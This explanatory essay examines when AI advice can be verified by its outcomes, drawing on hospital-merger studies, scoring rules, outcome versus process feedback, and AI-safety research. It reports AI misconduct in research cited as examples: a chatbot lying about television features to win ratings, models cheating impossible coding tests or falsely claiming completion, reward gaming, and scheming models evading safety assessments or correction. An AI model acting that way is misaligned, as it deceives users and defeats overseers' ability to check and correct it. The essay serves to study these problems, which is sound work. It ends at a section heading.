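# AI outputs that cannot be verified by watching them get used

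## What it takes to check advice by its results

People ask AI systems for advice on nearly everything: which medicine to take, how to repair a program, whether to sell a company. The commonest way to find out whether the advice was any good is to follow it and see what happens. This is outcome verification: judging an output by what happens after someone acts on it. The main alternative, process oversight, means judging an output by the reasoning, evidence and steps behind it, before or without seeing the result. Outcome verification has the obvious attraction that it often takes no expertise. A patient needs no pharmacology to notice that a fever has gone. (The fever might have gone anyway, and much of the difficulty starts there.)

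Some advice is easy to check by its results. Suppose an online shop crashes whenever a customer submits an empty discount code. The developer asks an AI model for a fix, installs it, submits an empty code and sees within a minute whether the shop still crashes.

Suppose the boards of two hospitals in the same city ask the same model whether they should merge. The model recommends a merger, and the boards go ahead. Five years later, the death rate is slightly lower, the waiting lists are longer, there has been a pandemic, and half the people who asked the question have retired. Everyone involved has watched the advice in use, but they may still not know whether it was good.

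Even for the code fix, passing a test shows only that the code does what was tested. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by a group that evaluates AI models, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already adopted. Some of the rejected changes were just badly written, while others broke other code or failed to fix the problem. METR notes that the models had one attempt each and no chance to respond to comments. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well out of date, so the gap may be smaller today. But the developer's one-minute check still shows only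 that the crash has stopped, not whether the change is good for the program.

### Five conditions

For a result to verify a piece of advice, five things have to hold:

1. The result arrives in time to matter, while someone can still change course or decide whether to trust the adviser again.
2. Somebody observes the result.
3. Somebody can compare it with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had they taken a different action.
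4. There are enough similar cases to separate skill from luck.
5. The output has not itself moved the standard of judgement.

The code fix does well on all of these. The developer sees the result at once, has just watched the old code crash on the same input, and knew before asking what a working shop looks like. Repetition hardly matters, because this crash happens every time or not at all. When chance affects the result, as it does with patients, one good result is much weaker evidence.

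A merger of two academic hospitals in Amsterdam in June 2018 shows how hard it can be to check merger advice by its results, even with excellent records. *Quality of care after a horizontal merger between two large academic hospitals* (Wissink, Schinkel and colleagues, 2024) analysed 573,813 admissions from before and after the merger and found no merger-related change in deaths over the first 20 months. The main analysis ended there, when Covid-19 arrived, but the hospitals expected to keep combining departments until at least 2025. The study also had no control group, and because it covered only one merger, it cannot show whether the decision was sound or lucky.

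Patients' ratings of the hospitals rose after the merger, but the merger may not be the cause. Ratings were already rising before it, and the hospitals switched to a different patient survey in 2019.

The merger didn't cause that switch, so it doesn't quite illustrate the last condition. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give a hypothetical case that does in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Developers train an assistant to maximise the satisfaction its users report. The assistant could raise the score by serving people better, or by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Users would report being satisfied either way, so their reports alone can't show which happened.

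Merger advice could have the same effect without any manipulation, just by including a list of indicators to watch. In Amsterdam the average length of stay fell by about 3.8% straight after the merger, or less than an hour per admission. A board that had followed its adviser's suggestion to watch length of stay would have seen an early success, but it would have seen no effect if it had watched deaths instead.

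### The result nobody sees

The comparison with the counterfactual needs some notation, which comes from statistics. Let Y be whatever the person taking the advice cares about, say deaths per 100 admissions. Write Y(1) for the value Y takes if they follow the advice, and Y(0) for the value it takes if they don't. The effect of following the advice is the difference:

effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

Both numbers describe the same hospitals over the same period, so anyone can observe only one of them. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

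In Amsterdam, about 1.1% of admissions ended in death or discharge to a hospice before the merger, and about 1.4% did after Covid-19 arrived. The 1.4% is Y(1), and judging the merger means comparing it with the rate that two separate hospitals would have had *during the pandemic*. Comparing it with the earlier 1.1% would make the merger look harmful. If the separate hospitals' rate would have been 1.6%, merging saved lives, but if it would have been 1.2%, merging led to more deaths. Even complete records don't contain that rate, because the hospitals had already merged.

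Holland describes two ways round the problem, and both rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

One way to fill in the missing observation is to assume that things are stable enough for an earlier one to stand in for it. Holland's example is a light switch. Someone who flicks it and sees the light come on feels they know what would have happened otherwise, because the room was dark a moment ago and would presumably have stayed dark. They would be less sure if the light had been flickering all evening. The developer likewise assumes that because the shop crashed on an empty code ten minutes ago, it would have crashed again without the fix. Wissink and colleagues relied on a weaker version when they assumed that the pre-merger trend in deaths would have continued without the merger. On that assumption they found no immediate change, but their estimate ranged from 14% lower odds of death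 to 11% higher.

The other way is to estimate the average effect over many cases. The average of Y(1) − Y(0) equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0), and the two averages can be estimated from different hospitals. Ideally, someone would decide by coin toss which hospitals merge. Since nobody does that, researchers compare merged hospitals with similar ones that did not merge.

Eren Bayindir, Busse and Schreyögg (2026) did this for Germany in *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke*, comparing 125 hospitals that had changed owner with 821 that hadn't. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate within 30 days of a heart attack fell by 1.24 percentage points in the acquired hospitals relative to the others (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 2.04). They found no clear change for stroke. The comparison assumes that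 death rates in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the acquisitions. They did so beforehand, which is encouraging, but nobody can check whether they would have continued to.

By contrast, a study of 246 acquired American hospitals by Nancy Beaulieu and colleagues found a decline in patients' experience and no evidence of better quality, according to Harvard Medical School's summary. So a board that wants to rely on averages has to decide which hospitals its own resemble, and it has to judge that from reasons rather than results.

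An average also doesn't show what happened in any one place. Suppose heart-attack mortality fell by 4 points in half of a group of equal-sized hospitals and rose by 1.52 points in the other half. The average would be a fall of 1.24 points, but the merger would have been a mistake for half of the boards.

### Checking an output and checking an adviser

People who check advice by its results tend to confuse three questions: whether a particular output was good, whether the adviser is good on average, and whether anyone can use the result to train the adviser. A result can be enough to answer one of these questions and useless for the others.

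The developer's check shows whether this fix works, but it gives almost no information about whether the model's next fix will. To judge that, the developer needs a fairly long record of the model's past fixes. An adviser who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a fair coin will get at least 7 out of 10 right about 17% of the time, but at least 70 out of 100 right less than 0.01% of the time. A hospital board asks for advice on a merger perhaps once in a generation, so it will never build up such a record on mergers.

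With probability forecasts, judging a single output is even less like judging the adviser. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, that doesn't prove the forecast wrong. People can check how the forecaster does over many days, but they need a way to score the forecasts.

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecast once it is known whether the event happened. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief, and *strictly* proper if every other report has a worse expected score. If S(p, q) is the expected score of someone who reports p while believing q, and higher scores are better, the rule is proper when S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q.

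The best-known example is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event it is (p − x)², where p is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is a penalty, so lower is better. Take a forecaster who believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7 and is wondering what to report:

| Reported chance | Brier penalty if it rains | Brier penalty if dry | Expected Brier penalty | Expected penalty under \|p − x\| |
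|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the Brier score, the honest report, 0.7, has the lowest expected penalty. This holds for any belief q, because the expected penalty for reporting p is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², and the forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when p = q. The last column uses the plain distance between forecast and event, which rewards the forecaster for claiming certainty, even though it looks just as reasonable.

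The example works because the forecast has no effect on the rain. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that the standard theory assumes this. This assumption fails for forecasts that people react to. A forecast about an action that nobody takes can't be scored at all.

A proper rule also gives forecasters a reason to be honest but doesn't make them knowledgeable, and a good score can simply mean that the questions were easy. Someone who says 10% every day where it rains on one day in ten will average a penalty of 0.09, while someone who says 50% every day where it rains on half the days will average 0.25. Neither knows anything beyond how often it rains locally. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat two forecasters' scores as directly comparable only when both have forecast exactly the same set of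 situations.

### Using results to train the adviser

A result that is good enough for checking advice may not be good enough for training a model. To train on results, a developer needs many of them, quickly, in a form a computer can score. A verdict on the merger that arrived in ten years might settle whether the advice was good, but it would be too late to help train the model, which its developer would have replaced long before. Code is much better suited to this kind of training because a computer can run thousands of tests while the model is still learning. The post *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives the standard explanation of why models have improved faster at some tasks than at others, which is that such training favours tasks where good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart.

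A result can also be usable for training and still be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that developers use to measure their models. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions because they enforce details that the instructions never mention, and others let incomplete solutions pass. A model trained on tests with the same faults would also learn whatever behavior those faults reward.

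*Outcome-based feedback* is one of two kinds of training signal that developers distinguish. It rewards or corrects a model according to its final result, such as whether the answer to a sum is right or whether a program passes its tests, regardless of how the model got there.

*Process-based feedback* rewards or corrects the individual steps a model takes. A person, or a second model trained to imitate a person's judgments, judges whether each step is sound, so the first model can get credit for a good step whatever happens later.

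Uesato and colleagues compared two ways of training models to solve school arithmetic problems, using models that are weak by today's standards. A model trained only on final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and a model trained to imitate human worked solutions got a similar share wrong, 22.3%. But when the final answer was correct, the first model's reasoning still contained at least one faulty step 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the second.

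As a rule of thumb, Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome-based feedback where there is a "reliable and complete evaluation metric" and process-based feedback elsewhere. Process-based feedback requires a judge who understands the steps. Uesato and colleagues mention computer chip design, where a developer can train a model on measured power consumption and chip area without knowing much about layout, but judging the same model step by step would take a specialist.

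## The case that use eventually shows whether an output was good

A specialist who judges a chip layout step by step can only reward ideas that she recognises as good. If a model proposes an arrangement that no engineer would have tried, she may well mark it down, even if measurements would show that the finished chip uses less power. The people who argue hardest for outcome verification therefore think results are a better test than expert judgment, even when experts are available.

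### Rewards from the world

David Silver and Richard Sutton make the most ambitious version of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Both work on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In a 2019 essay that The Decoder counts among the most influential in current AI research, Sutton had already argued that the biggest advances come from machines that use a lot of computing power to improve themselves, with little human knowledge built in.

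Silver and Sutton object to human prejudgement, their term for experts judging a model's medical advice, lesson plan or proposed experiment before anyone has acted on it. A model that learns from such judgements "cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human rater". In their example, a model that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and its raters would presumably have agreed. People got past such ideas by running experiments and looking at what happened.

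Their alternative is the *grounded reward*, a signal that comes from the environment after the model has acted. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. A model searching for stronger materials could learn from the tensile strength measured in a simulator, and a model trying to reduce global warming could learn from carbon dioxide levels.

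People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty is reporting a consequence, while an expert who approves the recipe after reading it is predicting one. Silver and Sutton would also count a user's report of how tired they felt after exercise or how much their head still hurts.

Nobody's idea of fitness is just a step count, so Silver and Sutton don't propose to pick one signal and leave it there. They sketch a system with two levels:

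- At the lower level, the model tries to maximise a reward computed from measured signals. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps.
- At the upper level, the user says from time to time how satisfied they are, and the system uses those reports to change which signals count and by how much.

A small amount of human feedback could then steer a large amount of learning that no human supervises.

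The best evidence that this kind of learning can surpass human judgement comes from mathematics and games. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by working with proof-checking software, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go by playing against itself. But software can check a formal proof or score a finished game exactly and almost at once. Silver and Sutton admit that earlier agents of this kind never moved from simulators to open-ended real-world problems. They think agents can do so now, because models can act on real computers and read real measurements.

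Both men have since founded companies to pursue the idea. Silver's company is worth $5 billion and aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs, according to Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Sutton's company, Oak Lab, is building agents that keep learning from their own experience.

### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), turns the tendency of AI to improve fastest at easily checked tasks into a rule. Verifier's law holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei, an AI researcher, adds a bolder prediction: AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five properties:

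1. *Objective truth.* Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. *Speed.* Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. *Scale.* Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. *Low noise.* The check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. *Continuous reward.* The check can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them.

One of Wei's examples, finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size, has all five properties. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that works by sophisticated guess-and-check, has worked on this problem. A computer can measure any proposed arrangement immediately, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon is a slightly better answer. Advice on a hospital merger arguably has none of these properties. People don't agree, for example, on whether a slightly lower death rate makes up for longer waiting lists.

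Wei supports the law with the history of benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. Almost all popular benchmarks of the past ten years had the first four properties, and AI has solved most of them. He also says that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. That weakens the evidence a little, because it leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. The record gives stronger support to his claim that AI gets good at checkable tasks than to the claim of proportionality.

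Wei's most useful point for this case is that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Checking a program by reading it is tedious, but someone who has already written thorough tests can check any number of programs quickly. An answer key does the same for a mathematics competition. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones will confirm many answers, but somebody still has to look up the rest.

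So a task that is hard to check today may become easier to check later. The two hospital boards could agree before merging on which outcomes count, start recording them, and find similar hospitals to serve as a comparison. They would still have to wait years, but they would get a much better answer.

Wei's own example of a task that stays hard is a diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but he thinks it would take years to verify whether that is good for a general population. A person who tries it for a month will mostly learn whether they can tolerate it. Suppose the diet cuts the share of people who have a heart attack within ten years from 5% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need to follow about 6,700 people on the diet and another 6,700 off it for the full ten years. Use can eventually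 verify the diet, but only if thousands of people take part in an organised study, and the person who asked for advice has to decide what to eat long before it ends.

### Rating advice after the outcome

Chatbots learn partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that get high ratings. People usually rate an answer straight after reading it, so they are guessing how the advice will turn out, and the advice itself can sway their guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether letting raters see an outcome first helps.

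The researchers built three settings in which a chatbot advised a customer: shopping in an online marketplace, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. In each conversation the customer had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the full table of features, but the customer had to ask about them.

The chatbots were two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. No people took part in the main training runs; a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, stood in for the customer, made the decisions and gave the ratings. Each task had 10,000 training examples.

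Liang and colleagues measured two things. *Satisfaction* was the customer's rating of the service on a scale from 1 to 5. *Utility* measured how well the customer actually did:

- U = 0 if the customer chose nothing
- U = −1 if the chosen option failed the customer's requirement
- U = (lowest price of any option that met the requirement) ÷ (price paid) otherwise

A customer who needs an 8K television and pays $1,000 for one, when the cheapest costs $800, gets a utility of 0.8.

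In all three settings, when the ratings came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training while utility fell. In the marketplace, average utility dropped below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the chatbot told a customer that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

Liang and colleagues then moved the rating to after the outcome. The simulated customer made a decision, the larger model simulated what happened next (for instance, whether the television met the requirement), and the customer then rated the chatbot. Utility and satisfaction now both rose during training, and utility ended above zero. When asked about the same three televisions, the chatbot said that none had 8K resolution.

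It may seem odd that a merely simulated outcome should help. Write s for the facts, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, and z for the customer's state of mind after the conversation. Let V(s, z) be how well the customer can expect to do if the facts are s and they act on z. A customer who rates the advice immediately is in effect estimating

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × V(s, z)

where b(s | z) is the probability that the customer now gives to each possible s, and the sum runs over all of them. With hindsight, the estimate becomes

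hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) × V(s, z)

where P(s | w) is the simulator's probability for s, based on information w that leaves out the conversation.

Suppose buying the television is worth 1 if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't, and a lying chatbot has made the customer 95% sure that it does. The foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. If the simulator uses a product table that lists no 8K resolution, the hindsight value is −1. The lie raises the foresight value but lowers the hindsight value by causing a bad purchase. The simulator may contain mistakes, but the chatbot can't change them by what it tells the customer, so it gains nothing by distorting the facts.

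The benefit carried over somewhat to other tasks. On one set of tests for made-up facts, where higher scores are better, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. Those choices gave the regret rate.

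| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost the same before they knew the outcome. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between those early ratings and how well participants had done.

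This is good evidence that feedback improves when raters know the outcome. It is much weaker evidence about whether raters will ever know it, because each task had a right answer that the researchers knew from the start, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. The utility formula even includes the price of the cheapest suitable alternative, so the researchers could look up how a different choice would have turned out, which nobody can observe for a merger.

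The outcomes in training also came from a model. For a merger, a simulator would have to predict several years of deaths and waiting lists, and the rater would be judging one model's advice by another model's forecast. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture long processes with many stages. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his cofounder Khurram Javed argue that the world is massively more complex than any simulator.

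### When the signal is the wrong one

A real, prompt measurement can still reward the wrong behaviour. Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give reinforcement-learning agents safe goals, makes this objection to Silver and Sutton. His examples include a boat in a racing game that scored points by spinning in circles, although its designers wanted it to finish the race. A model that earns points for passing software tests may likewise learn to replace the tests with ones that always pass.

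Byrnes expects the same of a powerful agent whose reward combines heart rate, sleep and steps. It might get its best score by forcing the user to do cardio forever. In a milder failure, an assistant rewarded for step counts could keep telling a user with a bad knee to walk further, and the step counts would look excellent.

Silver and Sutton reply that users can correct the signal. If a user complains of knee pain, the system can give less weight to steps and more to pain. They make the same argument about the thought experiment in which an AI turns the whole Earth into paperclips. People would show concern well before that happened, and the system could change the reward in response. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games them, but they concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

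Byrnes agrees that this sort of trial and error works today, and expects it to keep working for a while. But he thinks every combination of such signals would give a sufficiently powerful agent a bad goal, so adjusting the mix would only replace one bad goal with another. He also expects a capable enough agent to plan around attempts to correct it.

The first of Byrnes's worries looks too pessimistic for an assistant that only gives advice, since a user with a sore knee can stop walking. But this correction depends on what the user notices. Silver and Sutton give the user's satisfaction as an example of corrective feedback, and in Liang and colleagues' marketplace, satisfaction rose as the advice got worse. If users report their satisfaction before they know how things turned out, their reports could make the system's advice even worse.

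### Releasing models in stages

AI companies also apply trial and error to whole models. *Iterative deployment* means releasing systems in stages and using what happens at each stage to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, bases this policy on the expectation that AI will progress steadily. If the decisive system arrived in one sudden leap, developers could only rehearse for it, and would have to treat today's models more cautiously than their abilities seem to warrant, as OpenAI did when it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI now expects each model to serve as practice for the next, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

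OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) restates the case after a test of the policy. The company gave some of its staff access to a model that can work on its own for very long periods, then paused access after they saw failures that the tests before deployment had missed. It used the failures to write new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

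Learning from use succeeded here, but mainly as a way to learn about an adviser. The failures were visible to people who were watching closely, so OpenAI found out how the model tends to behave. If the same model had given a hospital board slightly bad advice on a merger, nothing would have alerted anyone. One of the fixes, a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions, is also closer to process oversight than to waiting for results.

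Critics worry about where the burden of proof falls. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the company's 2025 statement biases it towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (reported in Fortune, 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, rejects the idea that companies must press ahead to study the risks scientifically.

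OpenAI has since proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) keeps the stages, moving from research in sealed-off environments to closely monitored use by staff and then to public release.

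### Results that arrive, can be attributed and can be survived

This view depends on results arriving in time, and Silver and Sutton point out that even a drug designed with AI needs trials that can't be finished overnight. They count the delay as a safety benefit because it may slow down AI systems that improve themselves, but it also means waiting longer to learn whether the drug works. They want agents to pursue goals over months or years, and accept that a step that does harm in the short term may still help later. A user who sees things get worse in the first month can't tell a good long-term plan from bad advice, unless some early measurement reliably predicts the final result.

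Someone also has to be able to trace the results to the output. Silver and Sutton list both tensile strength and atmospheric carbon dioxide as grounded signals, but changes in tensile strength are much easier to trace. A materials laboratory can make a thousand samples, change one thing at a time and measure each sample. If a government follows an AI model's climate advice and carbon dioxide rises more slowly the next year, the cause might be the advice, a recession or a change in how much carbon the forests absorbed. Nobody can average out the other causes over many trials, because there is only one atmosphere.

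People also have to be able to survive a bad result and change course afterwards. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study could return a television they regretted. OpenAI could pause its long-running model because only a limited group was using it and the company had a safe fallback. OpenAI expects this to get harder, warning that the failures its tests miss may have greater consequences as models take on longer and more complex tasks.

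## The case that some outputs are never checked by use

OpenAI learned from its long-running model because staff could see the failures and recover from them. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022), who works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), considers what happens when people can't see failures or can't recover from them. He grants that most technical fields progress because people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. If that is enough to make advanced AI safe, he thinks humanity probably survives. He therefore wants safety researchers to concentrate on the cases where it isn't enough.

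In one such case, nobody survives the first failure. If a model's abilities jump suddenly, its developers may have to get the design right on the first try. A model might also behave well to deceive them, and then they would learn nothing from trying it out. But Wentworth spends most of the essay on simpler ways for a problem to stay hidden.

In one of his examples, someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that they can build in a garage. The generator works as promised. Its builder shares the plans online, and soon the whole world has clean power. But the design is also easy to turn into a bomb. Asking the model would have revealed this, but nobody asked. Using the generator for power doesn't reveal the danger, and thousands of satisfied users would only make the design look safer.

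Strictly speaking, use does reveal the flaw in the end, when somebody builds the bomb. By then the plans are everywhere.

Wentworth also thinks that training on people's ratings makes hidden problems more likely. He compares this training to a software executive paying developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers can earn the money by deleting the messages and letting the software fail silently. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot did something similar when it lied about televisions, although its ratings hid the problem only until customers learned what they had bought.

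A commenter on the essay objected that iteration works to different degrees in different fields, depending on how quickly feedback comes, how good it is and how many attempts are possible. The commenter added that people can recast a hard problem so that they can test it, and gave the example of *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer themselves. Nobody can try out a solution on a superhuman model yet, but researchers can propose a training method for a simplified case and look for a counterexample that breaks it. Another commenter agreed that making hidden problems visible is one of the main approaches, and gave this as the reason for studying what goes on inside models.

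The objection is a good argument against dividing cases into those where iteration works and those where it doesn't. It helps less with the final step, because a method that survives every counterexample on paper may still fail when someone relies on it.

### Safety assessments of advanced AI

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that one important kind of AI output can't be verified by watching it get used. They examine a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make the next generation of AI safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, developers deploy that model, and it helps assess its successor.

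Nobody can safely check a new model's safety assessment directly, because that would mean putting the model somewhere it could do serious harm and seeing whether it does. Researchers instead test the model's honesty, run experiments on weaker models and look for warning signs in the new model's internal workings. Somebody then has to judge how well these results apply to a powerful model in real use.

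Bowkis and colleagues call judgements like this hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which they define as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Recognising a bus in a picture is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people do it well even though the criteria are hard to write down. Judging what a body of research implies is much harder. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

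Physicists' mistaken belief about light did no harm before they corrected it. If safety researchers make a similar mistake, they may approve a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes of AI agents to be harder to spot, even if no agent is attempting sabotage. Their main reason is that training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 50, and training removes 45 of those. Reviewers will miss 50 of the remaining 55, and because they find so few, they may trust the work more than they should.

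Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model taking it that it is being tested. More capable agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow, and they can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

The last reason is that agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% probability of scheming, and each reassuring result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the ten papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend entirely on one shared assumption, they provide only as much evidence as one paper, and the probability is about 33%. Every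 paper could be correct within its own scope, and an assessment that treated them as independent would still be badly wrong.

There is some evidence that models misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures published in April 2026 for coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of attempts. Newer models have replaced both. The developers could count these cases only because they knew beforehand that no honest solution existed, and nobody knows the right answer to a safety assessment in advance. The figures therefore show that models make this kind of error, but don't measure how many reviewers miss.

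The rest of the case is inferred from how training works, and Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI research "could" contain more undetected errors than human research. They also doubt that splitting these tasks into easier parts, or training on easier tasks, solves the problem yet. OpenAI's limited release to staff showed that use checks some of the claims in a safety assessment. But a model that behaves badly only when it has a real chance to take control would pass a limited release as well.

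### Four classes of output

A fusion design and a safety assessment both escape checking, but for different reasons. Most outputs that results can't verify fall into four classes, according to which of the conditions for verification they chiefly break:

| Class of output | Condition it chiefly breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-off irreversible decisions | Repetition: there are enough similar cases to separate skill from luck | Whether to release mosquitoes carrying a gene that will spread through the wild population |
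| Policy advice | Comparison: somebody can tell what would have happened otherwise | Whether a government should rescue a failing bank |
| Long strategies | Time: the result arrives while someone can still use it | How a city should prepare for the sea level of 2080 |
| Outputs that change their evaluation | An independent standard: the output has not moved the standard of judgement | Advice to a school on how to teach and on which test scores to count as success |

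The remaining condition, that somebody observes the result, can fail in any of them.

Many outputs belong to several classes at once. Suppose a company asks an AI adviser whether its next, much more powerful model is safe to release. If the adviser says yes and people lose control of the new model, nobody can try again. If it says no and the company doesn't release the model, nobody finds out what would have happened after a release, so an adviser that is far too cautious looks the same as one that has prevented a disaster. Even after a release, problems might take years to appear. The adviser may also have helped to design the tests that define "safe". Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to produce their own safety measures eventually, and warn that any flaw in a measure would carry over into all the research that uses it.

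Fixing one of these problems wouldn't fix the others. The company could wait ten years for the results of a release and still not know what would have happened if it had held the model back.

### Never, late, costly and noisy

People often say nobody can check an output when they mean nobody can check it soon. One way to tell the difference is to imagine an investigator with unlimited time and money who can repeat the case as often as they like. If that investigator could settle the question, the result is late, expensive or noisy; otherwise, no result will ever settle it.

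Use can reveal harm too late to help the people affected. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. No laboratory test would have revealed the damage it did to people, because the test would have had to run for decades on a large scale. Public use became, in effect, that test, but by the time society learned the result, many people had breathed in lead for most of their lives.

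*Costly.* Nobody is likely to pay for a ten-year trial of Wei's diet of bison and broccoli, but a sufficiently determined government could.

Some outcomes are too noisy for a single use to show whether the AI's output helped. Suppose an AI interview coach raises an applicant's chance of getting a job from 50% to 60%. An applicant who gets the job has learned almost nothing about the coach. A trial with about 400 coached applicants and 400 uncoached ones would usually detect the difference. Detecting an improvement half as large would require about four times as many people.

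Some outputs can never be checked by use. Nobody can find out, at any price, what death rate the merged hospitals in Amsterdam would have had if they had stayed separate. Use also can't teach anyone about an error that kills everyone who could have learned from it.

By this test, much of Wentworth's essay is about results that come late. The faults of leaded petrol and the fusion generator both show up eventually. His worry is just as serious, since a warning that arrives after the disaster can't prevent it, but the lateness affects which remedy could help. Better early measurements could help when a result is late, and a larger study could help when it is noisy, but neither can supply a result that doesn't exist.

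Some questions have no later outcome that would show whether an answer was right. Wentworth quotes an example from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work, but trial and error won't help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for her. Bob can find out later whether Alice cut taxes and closed schools, as she said she would, but he can't find out in the same way how much he ought to care about either. He may be pleased with his vote four years later, but if his adviser changed what he cares about, he would probably be pleased whether or not he should have voted for her.

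Even if the hospital boards learned how both choices would have turned out, they too would still have to decide how much longer patients should wait to save one life. An AI model can give an answer, but no later event will prove that answer right or wrong.

### Goods whose quality buyers never learn

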